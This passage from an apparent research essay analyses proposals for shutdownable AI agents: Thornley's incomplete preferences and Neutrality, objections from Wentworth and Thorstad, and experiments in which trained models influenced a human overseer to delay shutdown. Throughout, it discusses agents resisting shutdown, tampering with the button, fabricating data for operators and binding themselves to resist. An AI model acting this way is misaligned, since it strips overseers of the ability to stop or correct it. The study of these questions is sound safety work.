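The result depends on the swaps being free and on the agent being able to randomise. If the swaps were not free, a utility function that gives great weight to losses in the B outcomes might favour leaving the button alone, and DSM would then permit it. If the agent had to make each swap either always or never, DSM would permit it to leave the button alone as long as some utility function in its set put B more than five times as far above A1 as it put A2.

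The result also depends on how the agent compares gambles. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson discuss two principles that disagree about this case. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes that the agent prefers. Swapping replaces a 30% chance of A1 with a 30% chance of A2, so this principle requires the agent to prefer swapping, as DSM does. Statewise Maximality permits an agent to have no preference against a gamble that is guaranteed not to give it a worse outcome, by its own preferences, than the other gamble would. Whatever happens, leaving the button alone gives the agent either the same outcome as swapping or one separated from it by a gap: A1 instead of B, or B instead of A2. An agent that compared its plans this way could either leave the button alone or make the swaps.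 Francis and Gustafsson argue for Stochastic Dominance, which would rule out leaving the button alone for a rational agent, but an engineer might still want to build an agent that follows Statewise Maximality.

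## Thornley's case that completion does not undermine shutdown

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes a claim that people in AI safety had repeated for about fifteen years. The claim is that theorems show an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley holds that none of the cited theorems shows this. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by following his policy of never taking anything worse than what it has turned down.

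In a later comment under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley conceded part of Wentworth's point. To avoid money pumps, an agent with gaps in its preferences has to be resolute, and a resolute agent in a money pump acts as if its preferences were complete. In the two-step pump, it behaves like an agent that is indifferent between the egg and the album and prefers both to the egg minus a dollar. An observer can always find such a complete ranking for a single decision tree, though Petersen's examples show that one ranking may not fit several trees.

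Thornley calls this a "functional" completion because an agent that reliably takes the album over the reduced egg might still be unwilling to pay for the album. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) treats a preference as just a reliable choice between two options. Even on that definition, the gap may survive. An agent that refuses the reduced egg only because it passed up the whole one might choose at random between the reduced egg and the album if someone offered it both afresh.

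His main reply doesn't need this distinction. He argues that trammelling can turn preferential gaps into preferences but cannot reverse a preference the agent already has. If the agent already strictly prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, completing its other preferences does not change that preference.

### Timestep Dominance

Thornley first derived this strict preference from a condition called Timestep Dominance. It requires the agent to prefer one option to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility whenever shutdown comes, and more for at least one possible shutdown time. He now uses a similar condition called Neutrality, which applies when both options leave the same shutdown times possible.

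Thornley gives the example of a misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then probably shuts down, with a 10% chance of carrying on and making two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of carrying on.

| | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
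| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time, and for each one, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip. Resisting yields a higher expected number of paperclips only because it makes late shutdown more likely, and the neutral agent has no preference between late and early shutdown.

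Thornley argues that trammelling would not upset this. For the agent to come to prefer a late shutdown with two paperclips to an early shutdown with one, it would first have to face a choice between exactly those outcomes, with one action ruling out late shutdown and the other ruling out early shutdown. To face the choice in the table afterwards, it would have to give a positive probability to something it had previously given a probability of zero, which an agent that updates its probabilities by conditioning on evidence never does. Thornley described the argument as new thinking and said he was not yet confident in it.

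The argument covers only completion that comes from choosing between a certain early shutdown and a certain late one. Wentworth's two button swaps combine causing some presses with preventing others, and the agent never has to make that choice.

### From gaps in training to complete preferences in use

Thornley wants to train agents to satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one of the agent's possible lives. The agent chooses at random between lives of different lengths, so one might expect it to choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

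Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world always chooses between gambles that leave the same shutdown times possible, never between options with known shutdown times. Early shutdown might be 1% likely if the agent resists and 99% likely if it allows shutdown, but early and late shutdown both remain possible either way. A competent agent would not rule out any shutdown time completely, because if it gave one a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind, and it would bet everything against that time for no gain.

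Thornley first extends POST to gambles, using three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. The agent then has preferences only between gambles that leave the same lengths possible. He adds that an agent with no preference between several things won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, someone who likes five ice cream flavours and has no preference between them won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel that picks one. This assumption and the extended version of POST together imply Neutrality. The agent then never resists shutdown, provided that resisting always requires giving something up and that the agent never takes an option when it prefers another available one.

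In his earlier comments, Thornley only hypothesized that the agent would not pay to change the odds. He now argues that training will encourage this behavior. Suppose a coffee-fetching agent choosing at random between two identical cups bribes the barista to hand over the right-hand one. This wastes its user's money, so training will discourage it. But this example depends on the user not caring which cup arrives. Users often do care how long an agent keeps working, so ordinary training may not discourage it from paying to run for longer.

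Neutrality leaves many choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and waiting is better if it comes late. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's expected utility given each possible shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. Waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent waits. Developers can set how much a dollar counts at each shutdown time by training the agent to be indifferent between suitable gambles. The agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing she does affects her chance of dying at any moment. Such a person would still save money but would see no point in trying to live longer.

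Neutrality+ ranks all gambles that leave the same finite set of trajectory lengths possible. If the agent only ever chooses between such gambles, its preferences over the options it actually faces are complete. Thornley accepts this, but says that the gaps in its preferences play "a vital but indirect role". Developers create these gaps in training by offering the agent choices between different lengths, and the gaps later lead it to ignore the odds of early shutdown.

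The completed agent still doesn't maximise expected utility, because it violates Independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to one between Y and Z. Neutral agents sometimes reverse their ranking when Z is added, because Z changes what they can expect given a particular length. An agent can therefore have a complete ranking and still refuse to give up anything merely to change the odds that the shutdown button is pressed.

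Ignoring those odds also makes the agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, but the agent still steals because it gets a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can shut such an agent down and retrain it to care about the law.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You will have more money if you don't pay, whether or not you go to jail, but not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. Thornley's agent has no such preference between late and early shutdown, so it makes no mistake by its own preferences. It still earns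 less for its user, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax.

Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary, since an agent that cares about people's wishes would honour a request to shut down. Thorstad concludes that anyone who uses Thornley's theorem about button-tampering to argue for catastrophic risk must also show that future agents will be largely unconcerned with human wishes, even emphatic ones. This objection bears on whether POST is worth the tax, but not on whether an agent trained to have POST would keep it.

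### Whether the agent would change its own preferences

Thornley argues that the risk of money pumps gives an agent no reason to close its preferential gaps in advance. If the agent knows a pump is coming, it can avoid the loss by remembering which options it has turned down, and if it doesn't know, the loss gives it no reason to change beforehand. Developers might foresee losses that the agent cannot, but they can choose to leave the gaps in place.

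This reply requires the agent to be resolute, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Thornley answered that engineers only need to know what trained agents will do. In his comment, he also argued that the objection could be set aside because the agents in question satisfy all the axioms except completeness. His later work undercuts this second reason, because neutral agents violate Independence too.

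Gustafsson also presents money pumps against agents that violate Independence, and Thornley grants that these might prompt a neutral agent to modify itself. The pressure to avoid losses could therefore gradually make the agent less neutral, even if its preferences stay incomplete. Thornley expects such self-modification to be difficult and to take significant resources. He also expects a neutral agent to choose the method that takes the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

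### When resisting shutdown is free

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could otherwise devote to its goals. A commenter under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* offered several counterexamples. An AI may have computing power that it has no better use for. If it is working on a long-term plan, the effort it diverts to seizing the button may matter only long after the first chance of shutdown. Making up data for its operators may take less effort than collecting real data. And if the button needs maintenance, the AI may save effort by letting it break.

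If resisting shutdown uses no resources and changes only the probability of early shutdown, a neutral+ agent is indifferent between resisting and not resisting. Under Thornley's choice rule, it picks at random among the options it doesn't rank below another, so it will sometimes resist. If lying to the operators saves resources, and so leaves the agent better off no matter when shutdown happens, Neutrality requires it to lie.

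Thornley discusses a related case, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because it is the most convenient site. He calls this accidental resistance and recommends several independent ways to shut the agent down. That should work if a factory blocks the button, but it helps less if the agent lies to its operators, since operators who believe nothing is wrong won't try to shut it down.

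In another of Thornley's cases, an agent that resists shutdown and survives would take this as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips in the second step, compared with three if it allowed shutdown and survived. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, and Neutrality+ favours resisting because 0 + 10 is greater than 1 + 3. Thornley replies that surviving after a token effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer a token effort, which in his example raises its chance of survival by only a hundredth of a percentage point. He also suggests making resistance less attractive to the agent, for instance by training in even a weak aversion to it.

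### Neutrality and the two button swaps

The two button swaps are harder for Thornley. The 40/10/50 figures come from the commenter who doubted that resisting always has a downside, not from Wentworth. We can treat "pressed" and "unpressed" as two lengths of life. If the button stays unpressed, committing to the swaps raises the chance of the better outcome, A2, from 20% to 80%. If it is pressed, the agent gets B either way. Free swaps therefore leave the agent better off at one length and no worse off at the other, so Neutrality requires it to make them. This means Thornley's principle forbids leaving the button alone when the swaps are free, whereas the commenter had worried only that it would permit this without requiring it.

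Thornley discusses cases with this structure under the heading of managing the news. In one, an agent will see a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent expects to earn nothing more. If it lands the other way, the agent will probably shut down but will earn $3 if it survives. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good. The robot raises the agent's expected total given late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33 and makes no difference given early shutdown, so a neutral agent builds it if it is free.

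If the robot costs $1, the agent won't build it, because doing so would leave the agent worse off at both lengths. But under Neutrality+, with a dollar counting equally at each length, the agent builds any robot that costs less than about 42 cents. The same goes for the swaps. Suppose A2 is worth ten units more than A1, and the agent loses one unit by making the commitments, whether or not the button is pressed. The agent gains six units given no press and loses two across the two lengths, so it makes the swaps.

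This changes Thornley's original position. The commenter had objected that Thornley's agent must refuse even a tiny sacrifice in B for a huge gain in the A outcomes, whereas a person would surely accept a gamble that added a billion dollars to one prize and took a dollar from the other. A neutral+ agent would accept it too. That makes the agent more useful, but a small loss is no longer enough to keep it from tampering.

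Thornley gives several reasons why managing the news should cause little trouble. One is that the agent must be able to bind itself in advance, because once the coin has landed, resisting leaves it worse off in some way and no longer brings any benefit that a neutral agent cares about. This is in tension with his reliance on resolute choice, since a fully resolute agent could plan to resist on good news and then do so without a robot to bind it. He therefore needs agents that are resolute only enough to follow his milder policy of never taking anything worse than what they have turned down, which would not make them act against their later preferences.

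Thornley also expects neutral agents to bind themselves in the cheapest way available, and he thinks this will probably be easy to notice. In his example, a neutral agent would build a robot openly to save 50 cents, even though doing so makes immediate shutdown 99% likely.

Finally, he expects the commitments to be fairly benign, since an agent can do nearly as well as possible by arranging to shut down at once unless the news is extremely good. The button swaps support this. If the agent always swaps A1 for B, then A2 is certain whenever the button stays unpressed. Swapping B for A2 as well adds nothing, so the agent won't do it if each swap carries a small penalty. The button is then pressed nine times in ten. DSM permits this plan along with many others, while Neutrality+ selects it. The agent would do little work, but it would never stop anyone from pressing the button.

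This holds only if the agent can cause presses. If it can only prevent them, preventing nearly all of them raises the chance of A2 given no press from 20% to almost 60%. A neutral agent would do this if it could do so without giving anything up.

### What the training experiments test

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce the random choices that POST calls for. Their agents move around small grids collecting coins, and each grid has a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns it a reward of

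λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant below 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length of life, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long life in the first two rounds. In the third round, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short life multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

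On new grids, these agents collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents trained with ordinary rewards. They scored about 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored 0. On this scale, 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly between two. Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the task. In 1,000 new cases, it chose the long life 436 times and the short one 564 times, and always took the best coin available for the length it chose. The same model trained with ordinary rewards chose the long life every time.

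They also gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. In the published example, leaving the overseer alone gives 21 coins if shutdown comes early and 46 if it comes late. Influencing the overseer reduces these amounts to 8 and 30 coins respectively, but makes late shutdown much more likely, which raises the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5. The model with ordinary rewards influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the model trained for random choice 47% of the time.

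A neutral agent would never influence the overseer, because doing so gives fewer coins at both lengths. A rate of 47% is about what we would expect from a model that had learned to choose between the options at random with equal odds, which Thornley says competent agents will avoid. So the result gives little support to his hypothesis that agents trained to choose at random between lengths will also refuse to give something up to change the odds, though a more capable model might behave differently. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to future work. Their experiments don't test trammelling either, since no agent faced a money pump or a series of trades.
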